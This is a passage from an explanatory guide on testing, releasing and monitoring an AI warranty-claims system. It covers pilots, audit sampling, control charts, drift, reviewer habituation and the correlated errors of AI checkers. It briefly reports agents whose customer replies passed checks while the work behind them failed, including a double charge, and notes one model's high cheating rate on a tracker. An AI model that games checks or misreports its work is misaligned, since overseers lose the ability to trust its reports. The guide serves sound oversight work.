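In the pilot, the system's decisions take effect for a small share of claims. Software should choose these claims at random, because employees would probably pick the easy ones, which would make the system look better than it is.

In Nubank's live tests, its new card agent raised the share of customers who finished without asking for a person by 4.9 percentage points (95% interval 4.1 to 5.7). Changing the model later added another 8.8 points, with no clear effect on customer satisfaction. Neither measure shows whether the bank's decisions were correct, since a warranty system that paid every claim, valid or not, would do well on both.

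Detecting a small difference in accuracy requires a large pilot. Suppose employees are wrong on 4% of claims and the system on 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the retailer needs about 5,300 claims in each group. Rechecking all 10,600 claims at 12 minutes each would take 2,120 hours. The pilot is better used to look for large differences and for things that the earlier stages can't show, such as complaints, or customers learning which photos get a claim paid.

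After the pilot, the retailer raises the system's share in steps, for example to 25%, 50% and 100%. Before the first step, it needs a written condition for rolling back, because people who have spent a year on a project will find reasons to delay. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) likewise recommends limited rollouts with stopping criteria set in advance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, puts full release last, after the organisation has tested its monitoring and its rollback procedure.

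### How many cases a test needs

If the retailer rechecks 300 randomly chosen decisions and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%. With an error rate of p, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. In general, finding no errors in n randomly chosen decisions gives 95% confidence that the rate is below roughly 3/n.

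Under this rule, the retailer needs about 30,000 claims without a serious error to show that such errors happen less than once in 10,000 claims. That is three months of claims and 6,000 hours of rechecking. If one serious error turns up, it needs about 47,000 claims. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures of AI agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic, so a test of a few hundred cases can easily miss the catastrophic ones. A limit in code, such as a cap on each payment, protects against these better than any test the retailer could practically run.

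The same rule applies to each type of decision separately. A random sample of 300 claims includes only about 60 refusals. If all 60 are correct, that shows only that the error rate for refusals is below about 5%. Running 30 claims ten times each doesn't count as 300 cases, because the repeats don't test how the system handles other claims.

A test that allows some errors needs a margin between the error rate it accepts in the sample and the limit it is testing. Suppose the retailer wants to be 95% confident that the system is wrong on less than 3% of the claims it decides alone. It can accept at most 20 errors in a sample of 1,000 claims, or 47 in a sample of 2,000. The system makes 170 errors in the 9,000 claims a month it would decide alone, or 1.9%. At that rate, it would fail the 1,000-claim test about one time in three, but the 2,000-claim test only about 6% of the time. The larger test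 takes 200 more hours of rechecking, and its main benefit is a lower risk of rejecting a good system.

### Consistency as a separate test

As in the earlier expense example, an agent that takes ten steps per claim, each right 98% of the time, gets about 82% of claims right if the errors are independent. If all the errors fall on the same few difficult claims, it can get as many as 98% right. If no claim has more than one error, it gets 80% right. Testing each step separately can't show where the agent falls in this range, so the retailer has to test whole claims from start to finish.

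Average accuracy also doesn't show whether a system gives the same answer twice. Two systems can both be right 90% of the time, though one always fails on the same tenth of claims and the other has a 10% chance of failing each time it assesses a claim. If the retailer runs every claim four times, the first system gets 90% of claims right all four times and the second only 66%. With the second system, two customers with the same crack may get different answers, and a customer who is refused can try again. The first system's errors are easier to find and fix, but until then they affect every customer with that kind of claim.

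*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a group counted as correct only if a model answered all four variants correctly four times each, 16 answers in all, the same five averaged 86%. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4% on this stricter measure because its errors were concentrated in a few questions. If each of its answers had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, it would have scored only 70%.

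These questions are harder for models than ordinary ones because the researchers kept only those that some model had already got wrong. A single person got about 91% of the original questions right. Misread images caused 73% of the models' wrong answers, which is a reason for caution when using a model to judge cracks from photos.

Agents do worse on business tasks, where they have to talk to a customer, follow a policy and change the right records. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), a test from the software company Salesforce dated 2 December, gave 16 systems 555 such tasks. The systems completed between 64% and 84% of them. Customer support was the hardest area, with an average completion rate of 56%. In 650 runs, the agent's reply to the customer passed the check but the work behind it failed. One agent charged a customer twice for a $15.50 order, and only a check of the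 records revealed it.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran each of 507 tasks, including refunds and insurance claims, 20 times.

| Test | System | Right on average | Right every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly and colleagues, 16 answers | GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Kelly and colleagues, 16 answers | Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Banerjee and colleagues, 3 runs | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85.5% | 78.2% |
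| Li and colleagues, 20 runs | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Li and colleagues, 20 runs | Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |

The last column isn't comparable between tests, because 20 successes in a row are harder to achieve than three. Within a test, the gap between two systems can grow a lot over repeated tries. Claude Opus 5.5 was 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29 points behind across 16 answers. Newer models would probably do better on the two business tests. These scores alone aren't enough to choose a system. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash had the best average in the Salesforce test but also the highest cheating rate on Gray Swan's tracker.

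The retailer can run its own test by submitting each of 100 claims five times, with the customer's message reworded and the photos reordered. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, score consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if the runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed. They found that such measures had improved much less than accuracy over two years of new models. They also exclude safety violations from the overall score, because an average can hide the risk from a system that is safe 99% of the time but causes a disaster the other 1%.

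### Testing the system, the reviewers and the queue together

The retailer should also test the AI and human review together, because customers get their combined result. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do this in *READY or Not*. The organisation uses one set of cases to choose a rule for which decisions go to a person, then tests that rule, unchanged, on new cases. The system passes only if the lower end of the confidence range for overall accuracy meets the target. If it fails, the organisation may not adjust the rule and retest it on the same cases.

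The researchers, most of whom work at Scale AI, an AI data company, tried this with 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patient records. Alone, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach 76% accuracy overall, GPT-5.4 needed a person to review 39.2% of its answers and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, presumably because Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to its errors. The method lets an organisation assume how well its reviewers perform instead of measuring their performance, which is risky, but it also calculates the minimum performance they need.

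The retailer's system decides 9,000 claims alone and gets 8,830 right. If the retailer wants 97% of all 10,000 claims to be right, reviewers must get at least 870 of the 1,000 doubtful claims right. Before review, 200 of those are wrong. If reviewers also wrongly change eight correct decisions, they can miss at most 122 of the 200 errors, so the minimum they must catch is 39%. The same system would meet the target with reviewers who catch 70% of errors but miss it with reviewers who catch 20%.

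The review queue needs its own test. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) treats review capacity as part of the control system and recommends tracking waiting times and reviewers' workload, because overloaded teams start to approve cases mechanically or bypass the check. The retailer expects 1,400 doubtful claims a month after Christmas, or about 350 a week. To test the queue, it can send reviewers 350 claims in one week of a quiet month. At 12 minutes each, the claims need 70 hours and the reviewers have 60, so if no queue builds up, the reviewers are probably rushing.

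### Why a short pilot can mislead

Reviewers change as they get used to a system. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, looked at 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with this change. They divide the total effect of advice into the effect of seeing it for the first time and the effect of getting used to it.

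Suppose employees who never see the system's recommendations decide 88% of doubtful claims correctly. In their first week with the recommendations, they get 93% right. After three months, when they have begun to accept the recommendations without checking them, they get 85% right. The immediate effect is a gain of 5 points, but habit then lowers accuracy by 8, for a total loss of 3. A two-week pilot would show a gain even though the system eventually makes decisions worse. A short pilot can also show a loss from a system that later improves decisions, if employees need a few weeks to learn when it is unreliable.

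Wang and Baiocchi also define a skilling effect, which is how using a system changes people's accuracy once they no longer have it. If the retailer removes the recommendations after three months and employees then get 84% right, while colleagues who never had recommendations get 88%, the effect is a loss of 4 percentage points. This loss matters whenever the system breaks down and employees have to decide without it.

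In many trials, each person sees the system's advice on a random selection of their cases. Someone who sees advice on half of their cases forms weaker habits than someone who sees it on all of them. In Wang and Baiocchi's models, such a trial understates the benefit if people gradually follow a good system more, and overstates it if they gradually start to ignore the system.

The paper's alternative is to randomise people. Some always get the system's advice, some never do, and others start or stop getting it at different dates. This separates the effects but needs many more participants. In simulations of growing reliance on the system, the design needed at least 175 people to estimate the total effect more accurately than randomising cases when habits were strong, and about 3,700 when they were weak. These results come from mathematical models, and the paper doesn't test the design on real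 reviewers.

A retailer with four reviewers can't run such a trial, but it can extend the pilot from two weeks to three months, start two reviewers six weeks after the other two, and compare their results by weeks of use. With so few people, this can reveal only a large decline.

### The release decision for the warranty system

The limits below suit this retailer, and other organisations would need their own. In the pilot, reviewers see all the doubtful claims, and the system decides only a random 10% of the rest.

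| Stage | Measure | Limit fixed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of 2,000 rechecked claims that the system would decide alone | Wrong decisions | At most 47 |
| Replay of 100 claims, five versions each | Claims with the same decision every time | At least 95 |
| Parallel run for one month | Share of claims marked as doubtful | 8% to 12% |
| Parallel run for one month | Payments above the purchase price or made twice | None |
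| Pilot for three months | Planted errors that reviewers catch in the third month | At least 50% |
| Pilot, including one week at the January workload | Average time per review | At least 10 minutes |
| Steps to 25%, 50% and 100%, at least a month each | Wrong decisions in a weekly random sample of 50 | At most four; otherwise back one step |

The 50% limit for planted errors allows a margin above the 39% that the retailer needs, because the test involves few cases. The weekly limit rarely causes a false alarm. A system with an error rate of 1.9% would exceed it in about 0.3% of weeks, but one with an error rate of 10% would exceed it in 57% of weeks, so the retailer would probably notice within a fortnight. Detecting smaller changes requires the larger samples that monitoring collects over time.

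The decision owner writes down the limits before the replay starts and signs off on each move to the next stage. A second person, who neither built the system nor gains from its launch, signs a statement that the tests followed the plan. If the decision owner wants to relax a limit after seeing the results, the retailer should repeat that test on new claims.

If the retailer switches the agent off, employees also have to take over its payments. At full release the agent makes 7,200 payments a month, which would take employees 1,440 hours, the work of about nine people. If the retailer has moved those employees to other jobs at the 50% step, customers will wait weeks for their money. The retailer should keep enough trained staff available until the agent has stayed within its limits for at least a month at full release.

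## Monitoring decisions after launch

Tests before release show how the warranty system handled the claims of that time. After launch, customers buy new products, the supplier updates the model and employees get used to its advice, so the retailer has to keep measuring the system's performance. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. Practitioners agreed that organisations should monitor AI systems after launch, but established methods were scarce.

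### Which signals change first

| What to watch | Example at the retailer | When a fault shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Share of claims with a video, or for a product the system has never seen | Within hours | Errors on claims that look ordinary |
| Outputs | Share of claims paid, average payment, share marked as doubtful | Within days | Wrong payments and wrong refusals that cancel out |
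| Reviewer behaviour | Overrides and minutes per review | Within weeks | Errors in claims that nobody reviews |
| Outcomes | Workshop findings and rechecked decisions | After weeks or months | Refused claims where nobody inspects the product |
| Complaints | Customers who dispute a refusal | After weeks or months | Wrong payments, and customers who give up |

The early signals are weak evidence of errors and are mainly useful for choosing which decisions to recheck. If the share of claims with a video jumps from 2% to 15%, the system may handle the videos well or misjudge every one, and the retailer has to recheck some of those claims to find out.

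Daily figures vary by chance. If a system normally pays 80% of the 300 claims it handles each day, the daily share will usually fall between 73% and 87%. An alarm triggered by a change of two percentage points from the normal 80% would go off on about four days in ten, and employees would soon ignore it.

### Drift

Drift is a change over time in the cases a system handles, or in how those cases relate to outcomes, that makes the system less accurate. It has three main kinds.

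The cases a system handles can change. If the retailer starts selling electric scooters, a system trained on kettles and phones receives photos unlike any in its training data. This kind of change is the easiest to notice, because the new product codes appear in the claims on the first day.

The share of cases that call for each decision can change even when the cases look the same as before. Suppose defects normally cause 30% of kettle leaks and customers cause the rest. Then a factory ships a bad batch, and the share caused by defects rises to 60%. The photos look the same, but a system that learned to attribute leaks to customer damage now refuses far too many claims.

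The right answer for the same case can also change, which specialists call concept drift. If the retailer extends its warranty from 24 to 36 months, a system that still refuses a claim on a 30-month-old product is now wrong. The retailer knows the date of that change, but it gets no notice if customers learn from an online forum that a photo taken from above hides the marks of a fall. Such photos are then no longer good evidence of a defect, and checks on the inputs are unlikely to reveal this.

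Some changes are seasonal, so the retailer should compare January with the previous January as well as with December. An update to the supplier's model can do the same damage as drift, even though the claims haven't changed. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops named rapid releases from vendors as an obstacle to monitoring. The contract should require notice of each update so that the retailer can rerun its test claims before the update takes effect.

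### Why unreviewed claims need an audit

Reviewers see the 1,000 doubtful claims each month. The system decides the other 9,000 alone and gets about 170 of them wrong, an error rate of 1.9%. The retailer can learn this rate only by having employees recheck a random sample of these claims, known as an audit sample.

Complaints can't replace it. Suppose the system can refuse claims as well as pay them, and its 170 errors consist of 120 wrong payments and 50 wrong refusals. Customers who are wrongly paid don't complain, so complaints wouldn't rise even if wrong payments doubled. If one in five wrongly refused customers complains, the retailer hears from 10 of them. The system also refuses about 1,750 claims correctly, and if 3% of those customers complain anyway, that adds about 50 more. If wrong refusals double, total complaints rise from about 60 a month to 70, which could easily be chance.

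Appeals are valuable for finding individual errors, but neither appeals nor surveys can show how often errors occur. One participant in the NIST workshops warned that most people ignore automatic requests for feedback and that only the unhappy tend to answer.

Everyday checking is not the same as an audit. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a survey in which 84% of UK organisations using AI said they check its output. Such checks can correct errors, but they may not show how many remain unless someone chooses the cases at random and records the results.

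### What a monthly audit can detect

If the retailer audits 400 of the 9,000 claims a month, it should find about 400 × 0.019 = 7.6 errors. The number varies by chance, with a standard deviation (sigma) of

√(400 × 0.019 × 0.981) ≈ 2.7.

A control chart plots each month's error count against a limit, usually three standard deviations above the average. Here the limit is 7.6 + 3 × 2.7, or just under 16, so if a month has 16 or more errors, something has probably changed.

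This chart is slow to detect changes. If the error rate doubles to 3.8%, the chance of finding the 16 errors needed to trigger the alarm is only about 44% each month, so the change goes unnoticed for a little over two months on average. Each of those months adds 170 wrong decisions at €150 each, so the retailer and its customers lose about €57,000 before the alarm.

The table compares some alternatives. Each check takes 12 minutes, and the times are averages.

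| Monthly audit | Reviewer hours | One false alarm every | Months to notice a doubling | Months to notice a rise by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 claims, alarm at 16 errors | 80 | 18 years | 2.3 | 9.2 |
| 400 claims, alarm at 14 errors | 80 | 4 years | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 800 claims, alarm at 27 errors | 160 | 24 years | 1.3 | 4.9 |
| 400 claims, cumulative chart | 80 | 27 years | 2.2 | 5.8 |

Doubling the sample costs another €2,400 a month. If the error rate doubles, the larger sample reveals it about a month sooner, which saves roughly €24,000. The extra checks therefore pay for themselves only if the error rate doubles more than about once every ten months.

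A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses that wouldn't trigger an alarm in any single month. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the formula, which for rising errors amounts to

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + this month's errors − k).

The constant k sets how many errors a month the chart tolerates. Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that the best choice is halfway between the normal level and the level to be detected. For this audit, k would be 9.4 to detect a 50% rise and 11.3 to detect a doubling. The chart in the table uses 10 as a compromise and raises an alarm when the total reaches 8. If the audits find 12, 13, 11 and 12 errors, the total goes from 2 to 5, 6 and 8, so the alarm comes in the fourth month, although no month came near 16.

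A CUSUM helps mainly with small changes. In a comparison published by JMP, which makes statistical software, for measurements that follow a bell curve, an ordinary chart needs 16 samples to detect a shift of 1.5 standard deviations in the average, while a CUSUM needs fewer than six. When the shift is three standard deviations, the ordinary chart is slightly faster. In the retailer's audit, a doubling is a shift of about 2.8 standard deviations, and a rise by half is a shift of about 1.4.

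The easiest improvement is to lower the alarm threshold to 14. The three-sigma limit is a convention from factories, where a false alarm may stop a production line. For the retailer, a false alarm means checking a second sample, which is acceptable once every four years.

Reviewers have about 11 hours left each month after checking doubtful claims and approving large payments. Even the smallest audit in the table needs roughly 70 hours more than that, so the retailer has to add staff.

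### Refusals that nobody can check

An audit, like a replay of old claims, is poor at finding wrong refusals because a second look at the same photo may repeat the first mistake. Lenders have the same problem with the applicants they turn down.

The German online lender Monedo, formerly Kreditech, once granted some loans without scoring the applicants. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) reports that these 1,967 customers defaulted 1.7 times as often as those accepted in the usual way. A higher default rate is expected because scoring is meant to exclude risky applicants. This rare sample made it possible to test the scoring model on the full range of applicants, including those it would normally reject.

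*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) used randomly approved Monedo loans to measure how badly a lender misjudges its model if it looks only at accepted customers. One of its four measures was the chance that the model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random customer who repays, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The true figure was about 0.80. Estimates from accepted customers alone were typically off by 0.12, and the paper describes them as too optimistic. In a simulation, a lender that monitored only its accepted customers would have expected 1.4% of new loans to go bad, when the real figure was 21%.

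Retraining a system on its own decisions can carry its mistakes into the next version. Suppose 100 customers report a cracked screen on a new phone, 30 of them have a valid claim, and the system refuses all 100. If the retailer retrains the system on these records, the new version learns from all 100 refusals as if they were correct, including the 30 that were wrong.

Kozodoi and colleagues simulated a milder version, in which a lender repeatedly retrained its model on the repayments of customers it had accepted. The model improved as the data grew, but the share of its approved loans that went bad stayed about 6 percentage points higher than for a model with data on every applicant's outcome. Counting refusals as correct did much more damage. When the researchers labelled all of Monedo's refused applicants as defaulters, the model's score fell from 0.80 to 0.67, worse than when they left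 those applicants out.

There are three ways to get the missing outcomes, and all of them cost something.

A lender can accept a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse. If 10% of its ordinary loans default and the random ones default 1.7 times as often, 1,967 random loans lead to about 138 more defaults than the same number of ordinary loans. Some of those borrowers will also be worse off for having received a loan they couldn't repay. The retailer can't copy this method exactly, because paying a claim doesn't reveal what broke the product. It has to inspect the product in its workshop, as it did for some of its test claims. If postage and inspection cost €40 per product, checking 100 random refusals a month costs €4,000. If ten of those claims are valid, the true share of valid claims is plausibly between 5% and 17%, or about 100 to 350 of the 2,000 refused each month.

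The retailer can also wait for later events that show whether its decisions on claims were right. For example, a manufacturer may recall a batch of kettles six months after the first leaks. Waiting takes no extra work, but by then the retailer has decided another 60,000 claims.

Outside data, such as a manufacturer's repair records, is available sooner but may not fit the retailer's customers. At Monedo, using credit bureau scores to fill in the outcomes of refused applicants didn't improve the model. The best method of inferring those outcomes raised the model's score only from 0.80 to 0.82. Inspecting a few products is probably a better use of the retailer's money than developing a sophisticated way to infer their faults.

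### Differences between groups

An overall error rate of 1.9% can combine a rate of 1.2% for 90% of claims with a rate of 8% for the other 10%, which might be claims with messages in a language the system handles badly. The retailer should therefore break down its results by language and region as well as by product.

In *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process with the right safeguards* (2026), the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, tells employers that automate recruitment decisions to test regularly for biased outputs and act on what they find. It mentions monthly reviews as good practice to consider, not as a legal duty.

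The expectation followed conversations with over 30 employers who volunteered to take part, according to the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*. Many already had bias dashboards or monthly reviews. The ICO's *Fairness, bias and discrimination* describes an employer whose software marked candidates green, amber or red after a written chat. The ICO found no evidence that this employer periodically reviewed the tool's decisions. The employer also didn't track how often a reviewer offered a job to someone marked red, which would have been an easy way to see whether reviewers ever departed from the software's rating.

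A common test compares how often each group succeeds. An earlier ICO audit found that suppliers of recruitment software often used the "four-fifths rule", according to *Nine takeaways for employment lawyers from the ICO's recent audit outcomes report* by the barristers' chambers Cloisters. The rule flags any group whose success rate is below 80% of the most successful group's.

With small groups, the rule gives many false alarms. Suppose an employer's software shortlists 30% of candidates from every group on average, and 20 people from a minority apply each month. The rule raises a flag if the software shortlists four or fewer of them, because that is below 24%. This happens by chance in about 24% of months, so a fair process will almost certainly be flagged at least once a year. If the software is unfair and shortlists only 20% of the minority on average, the monthly check misses it 37%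 of the time.

Adding up 12 months of figures solves most of this problem. With 240 minority candidates, the fair process fails the check only about 2% of the time, and the unfair one fails it about 94% of the time. The employer can look at the figures monthly but judge the process on the last 12 months, unless one month is extreme. However, a new bias may then take most of a year to show. The opposite problem arises with very large groups, where a ratio of 85% passes the rule even though chance can't explain the difference.

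Equal success rates don't prove equal accuracy either, and measuring error rates takes even more data. If a tenth of the retailer's claims come from one language group, the monthly audit covers 40 of them and finds fewer than one error on average, or about nine in a year.

The employer also has to know which group each applicant belongs to. The ICO found that most recruitment tools ask for this in an optional question at the end, and people who skip it may differ from those who answer.

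### Using AI to check AI

Since audits are expensive, the retailer may want a second AI system to check all 9,000 claims. The second system can find some errors, but it will often make the same errors as the first.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula. If the systems are wrong with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the chance that both are wrong is

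p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose the checker is wrong on 5% of claims. If its errors were independent of the warranty system's, it would miss about 8 or 9 of the 170 wrong decisions. If the errors had a correlation of 0.3, it would miss 89. Gorbett and colleagues measured average correlations between 0.26 and 0.42 when they read the judgements of 15 open models from inside the networks, though on simple factual claims rather than warranty photos.

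The checker may still be worth having. Its decisions differ from the system's on about 442 claims, and the system is wrong on 81 of them. If employees review all 442, catch 70% of the errors and wrongly change 1% of the right decisions, the retailer gains about €5,300 a month, before paying for the checker. But the retailer can't conclude that the system decided the remaining claims correctly. If it treated agreement between the two as proof, it would estimate the error rate at 0.9% instead of 1.9%.

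Choosing a checker from another company helped very little in tests by Gorbett and colleagues. With one method, pairing models from different families reduced the share of false claims that both accepted from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. That figure would be much lower at the retailer, because most of the system's decisions are right, whereas half of the paired claims in the test were false.

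More capable models may not solve the problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied over 350 models and found that the more accurate ones shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The study also found that a model acting as judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself.

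Confident errors are especially hard for a checker to catch. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*) compared language models with "decision models", which return only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. On pass-or-fail questions about chemistry answers and health advice, both kinds agreed with the human verdict 70–81% of the time. When a decision model called Jev was most confident but wrong, the language models repeated its answer 96.0% of the time, compared with an expected 50.3% if their errors were independent. For another decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive language models also repeated the errors.

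Adding more checkers has the same limit when their errors are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones (9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391)). When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel or better. The test deliberately included sentences on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" may be matters of opinion.

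Contradictions in an AI checker's answers can reveal some errors. For example, a retailer can ask the checker in separate requests whether a manufacturing fault caused a crack and whether something else did. If it answers yes to both, one of the answers must be wrong. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests of written answers, such contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models shared. The other shared errors produced no contradictions, so people still have to do the audit.

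### Alarms and the return to manual work

Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops complained that organisations often have no plan for what to do after finding an anomaly. Before launch, the retailer should write a plan that names a person and a deadline for each alarm.

| Alarm | Who receives it | Deadline | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A limit in code stops the agent | The claims employee on duty | 15 minutes | The agent stays off while the employee examines a sample |
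| A new product or file type exceeds 2% of claims | The claims supervisor | The same day | Employees decide these claims until they have checked 100 of the system's answers |
| The audit finds 14 or 15 errors | The decision owner | Two working days | Employees audit another 400 claims |
| The audit finds 16 or more, or the second sample 12 or more | The decision owner and the system's supplier | The same day | The affected claims return to employees |
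| Reviewers catch fewer than half of the planted errors over three months | The decision owner | One week | Reviewers get more time and training, and the retailer tests them again |

The second sample distinguishes bad luck from a real change in the error rate. It has an 8% chance of containing 12 or more errors at the normal rate, and an 83% chance if the rate has doubled. The extra audit takes four reviewers about half a week, or 80 hours in total.

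Someone should read the errors first. If nine of the 14 concern phones, the retailer can send only phone claims back to employees, which takes 120 hours a month for 600 claims. If the errors have no common cause, all 9,000 claims go back to employees, which takes 1,800 hours a month. A year after launch, the retailer may no longer have enough trained staff for that.

The retailer therefore needs a simpler fallback that works without the AI. For example, ordinary software could pay every claim for a product that is under €50 and no more than 24 months old, while employees decide the rest. If this rule covers half of the 9,000 claims, at an average price of €25, and one in five of them is invalid, the retailer pays out €22,500 a month that it doesn't owe. Having employees check those claims would cost €27,000, if the retailer could find the employees. They would still have 900 hours of work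 on the remaining claims, so customers with expensive products would probably have to wait.

The system can resume handling claims once someone has found the cause of the failure, the corrected version has passed a replay that includes the failed claims, and a new audit sample shows normal results. The decision owner should approve the restart in writing, because the growing queue will tempt people to switch the system back on early.

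The monitoring can fail as well. Once a month, the retailer should feed a known fault into a test copy and check that the alarm reaches the right person. The retailer should also question very good results. At an error rate of 1.9%, an audit of 400 claims has about one chance in 2,000 of finding no errors, so a month with none more likely means the auditors have stopped checking properly or the sample isn't random.

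## Letting AI change products, services and processes

So far, the retailer's AI has decided claims under rules that people wrote. Software can also redesign the claim form, the prices, the products and the order of the steps, and a mistake in the redesign affects every later case. For example, a change that makes the system refuse one more valid claim in every hundred costs about 80 customers a month €150 each, or €12,000 a month.

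### Designing a part

Suppose the retailer sells a kettle under its own brand and wants a lighter handle. In generative design, an engineer specifies the points where the handle joins the kettle, the space a hand needs, the loads, the material and the manufacturing method, and software searches for shapes that meet these requirements. In one common technique, the software starts with a solid block, calculates the stress at each point, removes material where the stress is low, and repeats. The aim is usually to find the lightest shape that can carry the loads. The engineer chooses among the candidates, and the factory builds and tests a prototype.

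In 2018 General Motors and the software company Autodesk presented a car seat bracket designed this way. It replaced eight parts with one, weighed 40% less and was 20% stronger. It was a proof of concept, so it gives little indication of the cost of making such brackets by the million.

The software removes any material that the stated loads don't require. If the engineer enters the weight of a full kettle but forgets that people knock kettles against taps, the handle may be too thin to survive a knock. A human designer would often leave some spare material, which protects against loads nobody thought of. The retailer might learn of the mistake only from warranty claims a year later, after selling 20,000 kettles. The handle's design changes perhaps once a year, so physical tests and an engineer's signature cost little compared with such a mistake.

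### Testing changes on customers

In an online experiment, or A/B test, software shows a new version to randomly chosen customers and the old version to the rest. The retailer might test a shorter claim form. Of the 12,000 people who start a claim each month, about 83% submit it. The retailer needs about 5,300 people in each group, which takes nearly a month, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 85% at the usual 5% significance level. A manager then adopts the better form, or software does so automatically.

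Experiments of this kind are routine at large internet companies, and they give good evidence because they assign people to versions at random. The bank Nubank, for example, recently ran live tests of its card-support agent. Microsoft once increased Bing's revenue by 12% with a small change to how the search engine displayed advertisements, an idea that had waited for months because nobody thought it important. But Microsoft has also reported that only about a third of the ideas it tested improved the measure they were meant to improve, while another third made no difference and the rest made things worse. If experienced staff are wrong this often, it's unwise to adopt changes without a test, whoever proposes them.

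An ordinary experiment gives half the customers the worse version until the experiment ends. A bandit algorithm shifts customers to the better version while the experiment is still running. In one widely used method, Thompson sampling, the software keeps a range of plausible success rates for each version. For each new customer, it draws one rate at random from each range, shows the version with the higher rate, and updates that version's range with the result.

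Suppose the retailer tests two layouts of its delivery page. After 200 people have seen each layout, 20 have ordered with A and 28 with B. The software would now show B to about 89% of new visitors. It would still show A to the others because B's lead could be luck.

A bandit loses fewer orders than a fixed test, but its totals can mislead. Suppose the layouts are equally good, and that 10% of visitors order on weekdays and 20% at weekends. The software splits 1,000 weekday visitors equally and then, after a lucky start for B, shows B to 900 of 1,000 weekend visitors. Layout A ends with 70 orders from 600 visitors (11.7%) and B with 230 from 1,400 (16.4%). B seems far better only because a larger share of its visitors came at the weekend. Comparing the layouts separately for each day avoids this error.

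A manager typically approves the versions and the measure, but nobody approves each shift of customers between versions. That is reasonable for page layouts but would be wrong for refund rules, because customers with the same warranty would have different rights while the software learned.

### Setting prices and stock levels

Stock software balances the cost of ordering too little against the cost of ordering too much. If a kettle costs €15, sells for €25 and brings €10 in a clearance sale, the retailer loses €10 of profit on each sale it misses for lack of stock and €5 on each kettle left over. Its profit is highest if the stock covers demand in 10 ÷ (10 + 5), or 67%, of weeks. If weekly demand averages 100 kettles with a standard deviation of 20, that means stocking about 109.

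Pricing software estimates how many kettles a retailer will sell at each price. If the retailer would sell 100 a week at €25, 90 at €27 or 70 at €30, for a weekly profit of €1,000, €1,080 or €1,050, the software chooses €27. People usually set limits, such as a minimum price and a maximum weekly change, and the software can choose any price within them.

These calculations are only as accurate as the demand estimates, which the software's own decisions can distort. If 100 customers want a kettle each week but the software stocks only 80, the records will show sales of 80, and a simple system will keep estimating demand at 80.

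Retailers have used such software for many years. Zillow's failed home-buying business shows why the software needs limits. The property company relied on price forecasts when it bought homes to resell, and it closed the business in 2021 after writing down the value of its homes by about $304 million in a single quarter. A cap on the number of homes bought each month would have limited the loss. A minimum price, which Anthropic's shop agent lacked, wouldn't have helped, because Zillow's mistake was to pay too much.

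### Redesigning a process from its records

Software can also propose changes to an internal process, such as how the retailer's employees handle claims. Analysis of the event log first shows where claims wait. A language model then turns the findings into proposals, and a simulation built from past event logs estimates how each would affect measures such as cost or time. Dumas and colleagues call such a simulation a "what-if digital process twin". A manager decides whether to try the change.

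Suppose that employees have to ask for a photo in 40% of claims, which then take nine days on average, while the others take three. The model proposes making a photo compulsory on the claim form, and the simulation predicts that the average time will fall from 5.4 days to three. However, the log covers only customers who submitted a claim under the old rules. If 5% of customers can't upload a photo and give up, the retailer loses 500 claims a month, about 400 of them valid. The redesign will still look like a success, because the average time will fall as predicted.

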